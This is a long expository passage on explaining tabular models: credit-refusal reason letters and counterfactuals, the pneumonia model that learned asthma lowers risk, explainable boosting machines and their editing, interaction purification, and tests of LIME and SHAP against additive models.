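The applicant's letter might list only "credit use" and "recent enquiries". Lenders need not explain how or why an item counted against someone, and the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Barocas and colleagues show that applicants may not even learn whether the lender wanted more or less of something. In their hypothetical model, people with two to four years in their current job do better than people with five or more, so an applicant who read only "length of employment" would not know whether theirs was too short or too long.

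The letter also doesn't tell her that she is 45 points short of approval. As Barocas and colleagues note, neither named method measures the distance to the cut-off. If she matched the average of the people just above the cut-off on both credit use and enquiries, she would have 40 + 15 + 27 = 82 points, and the lender would still refuse her. She could gain at most 40 points on credit use, 30 on enquiries and 60 on history, so only history could reverse the decision by itself, yet both methods rank it last. To pass on history alone, she would need an average account age of 20 years.

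A counterfactual explanation shows how far the applicant was from approval, which the stated reasons do not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change to the inputs that produces a different result. A lender could tell this applicant that it would have approved her if she had used less than 30 percent of her limit and had only one recent enquiry, a combination worth exactly 90 points. That is more useful than "credit use", but it doesn't show that her short history counted against her.

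Barocas and colleagues trace this difference to two purposes. Principal reasons are meant to show people what weighed against them, which they may deserve to know even if they can't change it, while counterfactuals are meant to show them what to change. An explanation built around the easiest changes could conceal that a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot control, which is a serious drawback under a law against discrimination.

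Both kinds of explanation can mislead people about what else will change when they act on it. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job restarts their length of employment, so they may be refused again even at the income the lender suggested. If they wait for a raise in their current job, both factors improve, and a smaller increase in income may be enough.

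The invented scorecard sets a similar trap. The table shows what the applicant would score after several plausible responses to her letter.

| Response | Credit use | History | Enquiries | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 | Refused |
| Opens a second card with a $3,000 limit | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
| Pays the balance down to $400 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 70 | Refused |
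| Waits a year without applying elsewhere | 20 | 15 | 40 | 75 | Refused |
| Pays down the balance and waits a year | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 | Approved |

The second card cuts her credit use from 70 to 28 percent, which gains her 25 points. It also halves the average age of her accounts and adds a fifth enquiry, which together lose her 20. Unlike in the heart-risk equation, each row of the scorecard depends only on its own input, but opening the card changes three inputs at once. No breakdown of the scorecard, even an exact one, would show her that.

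The successful plan takes a year, and the lender may have a new scorecard by then. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed.

### What the letters are for

Much of this criticism sets a higher standard for the letters than Congress did. Congress expected the reasons to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit", according to the legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote. For example, applicants might learn that they were refused because they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs or had too much debt. On this view, the letters were meant to inform people and help them with their next application, not to expose the scorecard. Someone who reads "recent enquiries" can check her credit report,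 discover an application she never made, and dispute it. She does not need a table of points for that, and a full list of what the lender considered might make the item she should check harder to find.

This is a good defence of the letters as a way to catch errors and to tell people what counted against them. It is less convincing when the letters serve as advice, where even a little more detail would help. An applicant who reads "credit use" and opens a second card in response gains only 5 points. Stating the direction and rough size of the change needed would disclose some of the scorecard, but far from all of it.

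Lenders have reasons to resist disclosing much more. Barocas and colleagues warn that offering applicants many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. They also point out that partial disclosure lets the lender choose what to reveal, and that the lender may do so in its own interest. For instance, it could explain how to qualify for a profitable high-interest loan when the applicant would accept only a cheaper one.

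### What an examiner could infer from a file of letters

If this lender follows the rules, every reason that comes from the scorecard is an item it scores, so an examiner with the refusal letters but not the scorecard or the applications could compile a partial list of its inputs. A prohibited item on that list, such as marital status, would be serious evidence in itself. The absence of an item would show little, because refused applicants may do well on it or it may never rank high enough to appear. A common reason would not necessarily carry the most points, because its frequency also depends on the baseline.

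The examiner could not recover the points or the cut-off. Under the all-applicant method, the cut-off does not affect the choice of reasons, so this applicant would get the same letter whether the lender required 50 points or 150. A person with 60 points would pass only at the lower cut-off.

The letters also don't show how the lender would treat similar people. Someone with the same credit use and enquiries but a 20-year history would score 105 and get the loan. A principal reason doesn't guarantee the same outcome for everyone who fits it, unlike the reasons that Zhong, Chen and Rudin designed for secretive lenders. Approved applicants receive no refusal letter, so the file cannot show whether staff made exceptions for some of them.

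If the examiner had the applications as well as the letters, they could learn more. Suppose a second applicant is identical to the first except for having two enquiries, worth 20 points. Under the all-applicant method, the shortfall on enquiries falls from 22 to 12. This is below the 15-point shortfall on credit use, so credit use becomes the top reason. If the examiner knew that the scorecard was additive and that the lender listed its reasons in order, they could conclude that two enquiries earn more points than four, but not how many more. Comparing more pairs of applicants would narrow the range of possible point values, within statistical limits.

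According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit, so outside analysts will have less data on why small businesses are refused credit.

The comparison of the two applicants is valid only if the lender used the same baseline for both. If it had ranked one applicant's reasons against all applicants and the other's against people just above the cut-off, the top reason could have changed from enquiries to credit use even if their applications were identical. Barocas and colleagues recommend that the law require lenders to disclose how they generate their reasons. A lender could do that without revealing any point values, and an examiner could then tell whether two letters differed because of the applicants or because of the baseline.

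## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

A scorecard's tables are short because people choose the bands. When software fits an additive model directly to data, one input's table can have hundreds of steps, and nobody chooses its shape in advance. Someone still has to read the table and notice any problems. The best-known example comes from research on pneumonia.

In the mid-1990s, a project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. Another method produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

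The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered asthmatic patients' death rate.

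The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight.

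### What the additive model found

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86 percent of whom died. They fitted an additive model with one shape function per input, then added interaction terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. The table gives each model's AUC on 4,352 patients held back for testing. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor.

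| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (many decision trees, added in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten interaction terms | 0.858 |

The additive models did best, though the differences are small. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it roughly level with the additive models. Medical experts on the original project had divided age into ten bands. When Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to the experts' banded inputs, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

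In the new additive model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these effects too. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the 1990s rules did not cover chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns until the new model revealed them.

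Accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so giving asthmatics low risk scores made the predictions more accurate. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model correct for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under existing care. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

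### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used open-source version of this method. It first divides each input into bins. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026) point out in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* that every shape function is therefore a step function, which makes each contribution easy to read.

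Training starts from the same score for everyone. The software then fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using only one input, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the score. It repeats this for each input in turn, cycling through all the inputs thousands of times. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) describe typical settings in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. Each tree has at most three leaves, the fraction is 1 percent, and training stops after 5,000 rounds, or earlier if 50 rounds pass without improvement on separate validation data.

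Because each tree uses a single input, the software can add up all the trees for age to get one curve for age. It then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error and fits a two-way table for each of the best pairs. It repeats the training on random samples of the data and averages the results. Repeating the training also shows how much each curve varies between samples. Finally, it centres each curve and table by subtracting its average over the training data and adding that average to the baseline.

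To make a prediction, the model looks up one value in each curve and table, adds these values to the baseline and converts the total to a probability. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age gives −0.27 to patients under 50, zero at about 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The table below breaks down the prediction for an invented 82-year-old patient with asthma. Only the age value comes from the published model. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent.

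| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.20 |
| Breathing rate | +0.35 |
| Asthma | −0.27 |
| All other terms | −0.08 |
| **Score** | **−2.00** |
| **Risk of death** | **11.9%** |

### One patient's breakdown and the full curve

A doctor who read this breakdown could spot the fault, because the asthma row has the wrong sign. The breakdown for a patient without asthma also contains a clue. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma. Centring makes the asthma curve average zero across patients, so the other nine each get +0.03. A reader who knows about the centring can infer from that small positive number that asthma lowers the score, and one who also knows the one-in-ten share can calculate the −0.27. With that information, a reader can recover the whole curve for a yes-or-no input from one breakdown, provided the input has no interaction terms.

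In practice, readers often see only part of a breakdown. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and for each of three example patients they show the six terms that raised risk the most. The asthma fault is dangerous because it makes risk look low, but a term that lowers risk could never appear in such a list. These lists also leave out much of the score. For the first patient, who has a 93 percent chance of readmission, the six terms account for only about 30 percent of the difference between the patient's score and the baseline.

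When an input can take many values, even a complete breakdown of one prediction may not reveal a flaw in the model. The pneumonia model's age curve drops after 100, probably because the data include so few people that old. The breakdown for a 101-year-old patient would still list a positive contribution for age, without showing that it should be higher.

The heart rate curve has no data behind it between 40 and 120. The recorded rate is zero for 91 percent of patients, meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. If a nurse replaced a zero with the patient's actual rate of 80, the model would calculate that rate's contribution to the prediction from this unsupported part of the curve. Caruana and colleagues found the gap because the curve looked odd. Breakdowns of individual predictions for patients in the data could not have shown it, since none of those patients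 has a recorded rate in the gap.

The full curve is therefore better for finding faults, although a complete breakdown of one patient's prediction could have exposed the most famous one, the asthma effect. Either way, the reader has to know enough medicine to recognise a fault.

### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. The table applies each repair to the invented patient and to an otherwise identical patient without asthma. The redrawn curve gives asthma +0.30 and leaves the value for no asthma at +0.03.

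| Asthma curve | Patient with asthma | Patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | 11.9% | 15.4% |
| Deleted | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Redrawn for asthma only | 19.3% | 15.4% |

Redrawing one segment of a curve changes the score of every patient in that segment by the same amount, here 0.57, and leaves all other scores unchanged. Deleting the whole curve also changes the scores of patients without asthma, who lose their +0.03. Neither repair changes the interaction terms, so any that involved asthma would have to be handled separately.

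The data cannot show how high the redrawn value should be. To find out, researchers would have to observe asthmatic patients who did not receive the extra care, which Caruana (2017) notes would be unethical, so the +0.30 has to come from medical judgement.

*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2025) examines how editing an EBM affects its results. The researchers trained the model to find overshooting tops in satellite images, which are bumps that strong updraughts push up through the flat top of a storm cloud. They often accompany severe weather. The model uses each pixel's brightness, texture and temperature. Bright pixels generally scored higher, as expected, but the brightness curve also had a spike at low values. The researchers first suspected shadows, then traced the spike to small, low clouds and other dark areas, and flattened it. They also stretched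 the texture curve and shifted it down, so that slight texture counted against a detection and strong texture counted more heavily in favour.

With both edits, the model found 14.4 percent of the labelled pixels, up from 7.0 percent, while the share of its detections that matched a label fell from 51.9 to 48.7 percent. These figures are weak evidence about the edits because the labels mark storm convection in general, so a perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labelled pixels. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on individual images.

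They left the interaction terms alone, and one of these still gives high scores to pixels that are both dark and cold, which helps the model find tops that lie in shadow. Someone who read only the edited brightness curve would wrongly conclude that darkness always counts against a detection. This remaining pattern is useful, but an unwanted one could survive an edit in the same way.

### An edit that made a correct prediction wrong

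Hsiao and colleagues edited both the curves and the interaction terms of an EBM that predicts lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground when an earthquake liquefies the soil. Their data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with lateral spreading at 3,055 of them. The model has five inputs: groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, distance to the nearest river and slope.

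Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, because more of the soil is saturated. But the model lowered the score of sites with groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and only two of them had spread. The researchers suspect that a factor missing from the model's data, such as soil type, had protected the rest.

They replaced the curves for groundwater and shaking with smooth ones that only fall or only rise, and the curve for river distance with a single step. For the interactions among these three inputs, they built new tables from the edited curves and scaled them to the range of the old ones. They then replaced any cell where the two tables differed by more than 40 percent of that range. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80 to 75 percent. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong.

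One of the spoiled predictions was for site 2639, which lies 90 metres from a river and shook hard but did not spread. In the original model, the interaction between river distance and shaking contributed −3.7, and the model correctly predicted no spreading. After the edits, the same term contributed +3.2, and the model wrongly predicted spreading. That change alone multiplies the site's predicted odds of spreading by about a thousand. The size of the change is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the range of the table that the researchers were correcting.

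Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model is still more trustworthy, because its reasoning matches the physics and the original was right for the wrong reason. This argument is weaker here than in the pneumonia case. The pneumonia model's accuracy on past patients was misleading because using the model in a hospital would change how doctors treat asthmatics, whereas predicting that a site will not spread does not change the ground. If protective soil underlies the sites with shallow groundwater in Christchurch, the original model's negative score is useful there. The edited model might do better in another city where shallow groundwater does not go with the same soil, but all the test sites come from one earthquake, so the test can't show whether it would.

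### Correlated inputs

The edited soil model may also retain some of what the researchers tried to remove, because they did not change what it had learned from elevation. They left that part as it was because the physical meaning of elevation was unclear, although they suspect it partly stands in for closeness to a river or for soil type.

The pneumonia model has the same weakness. Its inputs include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which presumably go with asthma. If these also lower the predicted risk, patients with asthma will still get scores that are too low after someone deletes the asthma curve. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining curves change when someone removes a correlated input and refits the model, so the other respiratory inputs could take on asthma's effect. Editing the finished model at least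 leaves their curves unchanged.

*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) shows how EBMs divide a pattern between inputs that share it. In a simulation with a million cases, a model given two copies of the same input learned two identical curves, each carrying half of the pattern. If the pneumonia data recorded asthma twice, asthma's contribution of −0.27 would split into two of about −0.135. Each would look less important, and deleting one would fix only half of the fault.

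Their remedy is to measure the importance of groups. For each case, they add up the contributions of all the inputs in a group and ignore the sign of the total, then average over all cases:

group importance = average of |sum of the group's contributions|

Opposite contributions can cancel out when they are added before their signs are dropped. For example, if one input raises a person's score by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the pair counts as zero for that person.

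Bosschieter and colleagues applied this to a model of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents. Emotional stability was the most important single input, but five of the nine groups ranked above it. The top group contained measures of life events and trauma, which are highly correlated and mostly have low importance individually. In a second model, of deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement, a group of neighbourhood measures such as income, education and internet access was about eight times as important as race. But if race correlates with these measures, the EBM will have divided their shared pattern among them, so the figure for race doesn't capture everything the model could have learned from race alone.

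Adding the contributions of asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease for one patient would also show how far respiratory conditions together lower that patient's score. But someone has to decide which inputs to group, and the breakdown doesn't show which inputs are correlated.

### One function, several breakdowns

Interaction terms create a further problem, because the same model can divide its score between curves and interaction terms in more than one way. Suppose an invented model adds 1 to the score of patients who have both a fever and confusion, and adds nothing for anyone else:

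| | Not confused | Confused |
|---|---|---|
| **No fever** | 0 | 0 |
| **Fever** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common. The next table shows three ways to write this function, with the contributions for a patient with both symptoms. The last column shows the patient's total with the fever curve deleted.

| Version | Baseline | Fever | Confusion | Interaction | Total | Fever curve deleted |
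|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The three versions give every patient the same score, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them. But fever contributes nothing in version A and half a point in version B, and the interaction changes sign between them. Deleting the fever curve to repair the model therefore has no effect in version A but halves this patient's total in version B. Correcting the patient's record to show no fever lowers the total from 1 to 0 in every version, provided the model recomputes the contributions of both the fever curve and the interaction.

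Centring determines how much of the score belongs in the baseline, but not how the rest is divided among the terms. Hsiao and colleagues describe it as the step that gives two equivalent models the same score in each term. However, the curves and interaction tables in versions A, B and C all average zero, so centring can't determine which version to use.

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) propose a stricter rule that an interaction term should contain only what the single-input curves cannot express. Every row and every column of its table must therefore average zero. Their method, purification, moves any nonzero average out of the table and into the curves.

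Version A's interaction table contains +0.75 for patients with both symptoms and −0.25 for everyone else. The fever row averages +0.25 and the no-fever row −0.25, so purification moves those amounts to the fever curve. That leaves zeros in the no-fever row, and −0.50 and +0.50 in the fever row. The no-confusion column now averages −0.25 and the confusion column +0.25, so those amounts move to the confusion curve. The remaining table has +0.25 where both symptoms are present or both are absent, and −0.25 where only one is present. This is version C, and starting from version B gives the same result.

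The answer is unique only for a given population, because the averages depend on how common each combination is. If a fifth of patients had a fever and a fifth were confused, independently of each other, the purified breakdown for the same patient would have a baseline of 0.04, 0.16 for each symptom and 0.64 for the interaction. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right population is the real one but acknowledge that researchers have to estimate it from limited data. In their model of intensive care deaths, the curve for a kidney test changed noticeably with the estimate they used.

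Purification can remove absurd readings. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Other terms offset this in the model's predictions, and purification removed the effect. EBMs need purification less than many models do because they fit the single-input curves first, and Bosschieter and colleagues report that EBM training now includes it. But when someone edits an interaction table after training, as Hsiao and colleagues did, its rows and columns may no longer average zero.

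### Equally accurate models with different curves

Purification makes different descriptions of one function agree, but it cannot reconcile two models that compute different functions and predict equally well. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared additive models from several algorithms on ten datasets. One dataset records whether 6,172 Florida defendants reoffended. An additive model built from splines, which are smooth curves, showed a strong effect of race. A version of the EBM that picks the most useful input at each step, instead of cycling through the inputs, showed almost none. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, respectively.

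A defendant's breakdown would therefore show a large contribution from race under one model and almost none under the other, though both breakdowns would be exact. Chang and colleagues warn that the second model may only look unbiased. An algorithm that relies on a few strong inputs can learn a racial pattern through something correlated with race, such as a postcode, and leave the curve for race flat. They prefer the ordinary EBM for finding bias because it spreads a shared pattern over all the inputs that reflect it.

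Changing the settings of a single algorithm can have a similar effect. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) tuned an EBM that predicts income, penalising settings that gave men and women high-income predictions at different rates. The average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They conclude that the model relies less on sex, which may be true, but other inputs could have taken over part of the pattern.

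Chang and colleagues also tested how well each algorithm recovers known curves. They kept the real patients' inputs but generated new outcomes from additive models they had built, using five types in turn. For each type, they rated the algorithms from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The table shows each algorithm's lowest rating on the pneumonia data, next to its AUC on the real outcomes.

| Algorithm | AUC | Lowest rating for recovering known curves |
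|---|---|---|
| Fused lasso (penalises changes between neighbouring values) | 0.853 | 64 |
| Boosted trees with one split each | 0.850 | 60 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 40 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 4 |
| EBM that picks the most useful input next | 0.847 | 0 |

The ratings are relative, so a zero doesn't mean an algorithm got everything wrong. But the spline model was almost exactly as accurate as the EBM and the fused lasso, yet its curves could be much further from the truth. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues had found a spline model closer in accuracy to logistic regression, so users would have had a reason to avoid it, which they don't have with Chang and colleagues' version.

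Smooth curves can also hide the kind of fault that made the pneumonia model famous. In a separate intensive care dataset, Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's predicted risk dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds, much as they did patients with asthma. The spline and fused lasso models did not show these dips.

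Yet when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the dips in the real data may therefore come from the algorithm. The pneumonia model's age curve has similar jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may cause the first, and propose checking the second by refitting the model on other samples. Refitting it with a different algorithm would also help, because a tree-based model might produce the same false jump in every sample.

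## Testing LIME and SHAP on models whose contributions are known

The contributions so far have come directly from each model's formula. In practice, many people get them from LIME or SHAP, which only run the model on chosen inputs and work from its outputs. The two methods can therefore explain a neural network as easily as a scorecard, but nobody can check their answers on a neural network because its true contributions are unknown. An additive model's contributions are known, so it can be used to test both methods. A theorem guarantees that one version of SHAP recovers these contributions exactly, yet SHAP often appeared to fail on additive models in the largest experiment.

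### How LIME works

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) describes how LIME fits a linear model around one case. LIME first standardizes the inputs by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then generates random cases near that case and runs the model being explained on them. Finally, it fits a linear regression to the outputs, usually giving closer cases more weight, and reports the coefficients. Users can limit the explanation to the inputs with the largest coefficients.

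The appointment model is linear, so every sampled score lies exactly on its plane and the regression recovers its weights of 0.05 per day waited and 0.6 per earlier miss. These weights are slopes. To get contributions, a user still has to multiply each one by the patient's value or by that value's difference from the average.

In the stepped version of that model, any wait above 20 days adds an extra 1.0, and the slope LIME gives for waiting time depends on the size of the neighbourhood it samples. For the patient who waited 30 days, suppose LIME samples waits evenly between 25 and 35 days and weights them equally. All the samples lie above the step, so the slope is zero. If it samples between 10 and 50 days instead, the slope is 0.028 per day. That slope implies that correcting the wait to 22 days would lower the score by 0.22, but the score would not change. In both cases, LIME fits its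 samples as well as a straight line can.

### How SHAP works

SHAP averages an input's effect over all orders in which inputs can be revealed. Before anything is known, the best guess at the score is the average, and an input's effect is how much revealing it changes the guess. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory:

contribution of input i = sum over sets S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

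Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is its size. The value v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are two orderings, so each fraction is one half.

Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples some of them and estimates the contributions by regression. Faster exact methods exist for some models, including decision trees.

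The formula doesn't specify how to calculate an expected score when some inputs are missing. The two versions that Chen and colleagues compared on their mortality model do this differently. Interventional SHAP, the version that ignores correlations, fills in the missing inputs with values from the whole dataset. Observational SHAP fills them in with values typical of cases that share the known inputs. (The word "interventional" refers to setting the model's inputs by hand. It does not mean that the contributions describe the effects of real interventions on a patient.)

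### An unused input that gets most of the credit

Suppose a model's score is the patient's waiting time, measured in standard deviations from the average. The clinic also records how far away each patient lives, but the model doesn't use it. Waiting time and distance are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8. One patient's waiting time is 1 standard deviation above average, and their distance is 2 standard deviations above. The table gives the expected score for each set of known inputs.

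| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |
| Distance | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when distance is known and the wait is not. Observational SHAP infers from the long distance that the wait is probably long too, and expects a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Averaging over the two orders gives these contributions:

| | Interventional | Observational |
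|---|---|---|
| Wait | +1 | +0.2 |
| Distance | 0 | +0.8 |

Both breakdowns add up to 1, but correcting the patient's distance would not change the score, and correcting the wait to the average would lower it by 1.0, not 0.2. Only the interventional breakdown matches both results. In general, if the correlation is ρ, observational SHAP credits the unused input with ρ/2 times that input's value.

Observational SHAP has a further problem when the model uses both inputs. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) analyze the model x₁ + x₂, where the inputs have correlation ρ. The observational contribution of x₁ is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. If ρ = 0.8, two people with x₁ = 1 but x₂ values of 0 and 2 get contributions of 1.4 and 0.6 for x₁. The model has a single shape function for x₁, and no collection of observational breakdowns would trace it.

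### Why interventional SHAP recovers an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP does recover the shape functions of an additive model without interaction terms. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Write the score as a constant plus one shape function per input:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

When only the inputs in S are known, each known input adds its actual value g(x) to the expected score. Each unknown input adds its average, written E[g]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the inputs are correlated, so the expected score is

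v(S) = c + (sum of g(x) over known inputs) + (sum of E[g] over unknown inputs)

Revealing input i replaces its average with its actual value and changes nothing else:

v(S with i) − v(S) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ]

The difference doesn't depend on which inputs came before, so averaging over the orders doesn't change it. The contribution of input i is therefore its shape function minus that function's average.

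The argument fails for observational SHAP when inputs are correlated, because revealing one input also changes the expected values of the unknown ones. If the inputs are independent, the two versions agree and both recover the shape functions.

Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the theorem on a real model. They trained an additive model on California census data to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. For the input that codes where a person works, the SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's jagged curve. LIME could not have reproduced this curve because it gives the input only one slope per case.

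Bordt and von Luxburg point out that SHAP values depend on the case's own input values and not on its neighbourhood. They therefore don't describe the model's slope near the case, and a patient just above a step gets the same contribution as a patient far above it.

### What interaction terms change

In the heart-risk equation, SHAP split each interaction term equally between its two inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the same rule holds for terms of any size:

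contribution of i = own term + ½ (its pair terms) + ⅓ (its three-way terms) + …

The choice between interventional and observational averages determines which decomposition of the model these terms come from. Because of the even split, readers can't tell whether there was an interaction. This can be seen by comparing the earlier model, which adds 1 to the score only for patients with both fever and confusion, with an additive model when all four combinations of fever and confusion are equally common.

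| Patient | Interaction model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | −0.50 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Confusion only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both symptoms | 1 | 1 |

For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives the same breakdown under both models, a baseline of 0.25 plus 0.375 for each symptom. If the same patient had no fever, the score would drop to 0 in the interaction model and to 0.25 in the additive one.

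Explaining more cases would reveal the difference. Under the interaction model, a patient with fever but no confusion gets a contribution of 0.125 for fever, so fever's contribution varies among patients who have it. Bordt and von Luxburg found similar variation in a model that predicts income from the most similar people in the data. Its SHAP values for age are scattered around a curve because each one includes shares of age's interactions with other inputs.

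To address this, Bordt and von Luxburg propose a family of explanations called n-Shapley values, which give separate rows to interactions of up to n inputs. If n is at least as large as the model's largest interaction, the explanation recovers every term. With n = 2, the patient with both symptoms would get the purified breakdown, with 0.25 for each symptom and 0.25 for the pair, which distinguishes the two models. These explanations are longer, and large interactions are hard to estimate accurately. In a simulation, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way interaction needed impractically many samples. With too few samples, the estimates included smaller interactions that did not exist.

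### The test on 40 datasets

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of LIME and SHAP on simple models, using 40 public tabular datasets. They fitted linear regressions to 20 of the datasets to predict a number, and both logistic regression and naive Bayes to the other 20 to predict a class. Naive Bayes estimates how common each input value is within each class, then combines these estimates as if the inputs were independent within each class.

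Each of the three models computes a score by adding one term per input. For linear and logistic regression, the researchers took an input's true contribution to be its weight times its value. For naive Bayes, they fitted a bell curve to each input in each class and took the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves' heights at the case's value. For the classification models, they explained the log-odds rather than the probabilities so that the contributions would add up.

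They generated 5,000 samples per explanation for LIME and for Kernel SHAP. They also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one input with the values from other cases and averages the change in the output. For each case, they ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their contributions and compared the ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows averages over the datasets.

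| Model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues expected a good method's correlations to average above about 0.7 on a dataset, and certainly no lower than 0.5. LIME and SHAP both averaged above 0.7 on all 20 linear regressions. On logistic regression, the results depended heavily on the dataset, with SHAP averaging 0.90 on data about forged banknotes and −0.06 on census data about income. Results also varied between cases in the same dataset. On the census data, LIME's correlations covered nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

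The differences between the methods were statistically significant only for linear regression, so the table does not show which one is best for the other two models. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people should not trust these explanations for high-stakes classification.

### Why an exact breakdown can fail this test

The contrast between linear and logistic regression is puzzling, because the log-odds of a logistic regression is a weighted sum, like the output of a linear regression, and the theorem applies equally to both. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the methods may perform poorly because they fit linear models to probabilities, or because classifiers have more complex boundaries. Neither suggestion fits this experiment, because the methods were used to explain log-odds.

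The baseline is a better candidate. Weight times value measures a contribution from zero, whereas SHAP measures it from the average. Subtracting each input's average contribution from its term and adding it to the constant leaves the function unchanged, so SHAP's breakdown is just as true to the model. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) nevertheless defend weight times value as the "only" decomposition that the model uses.

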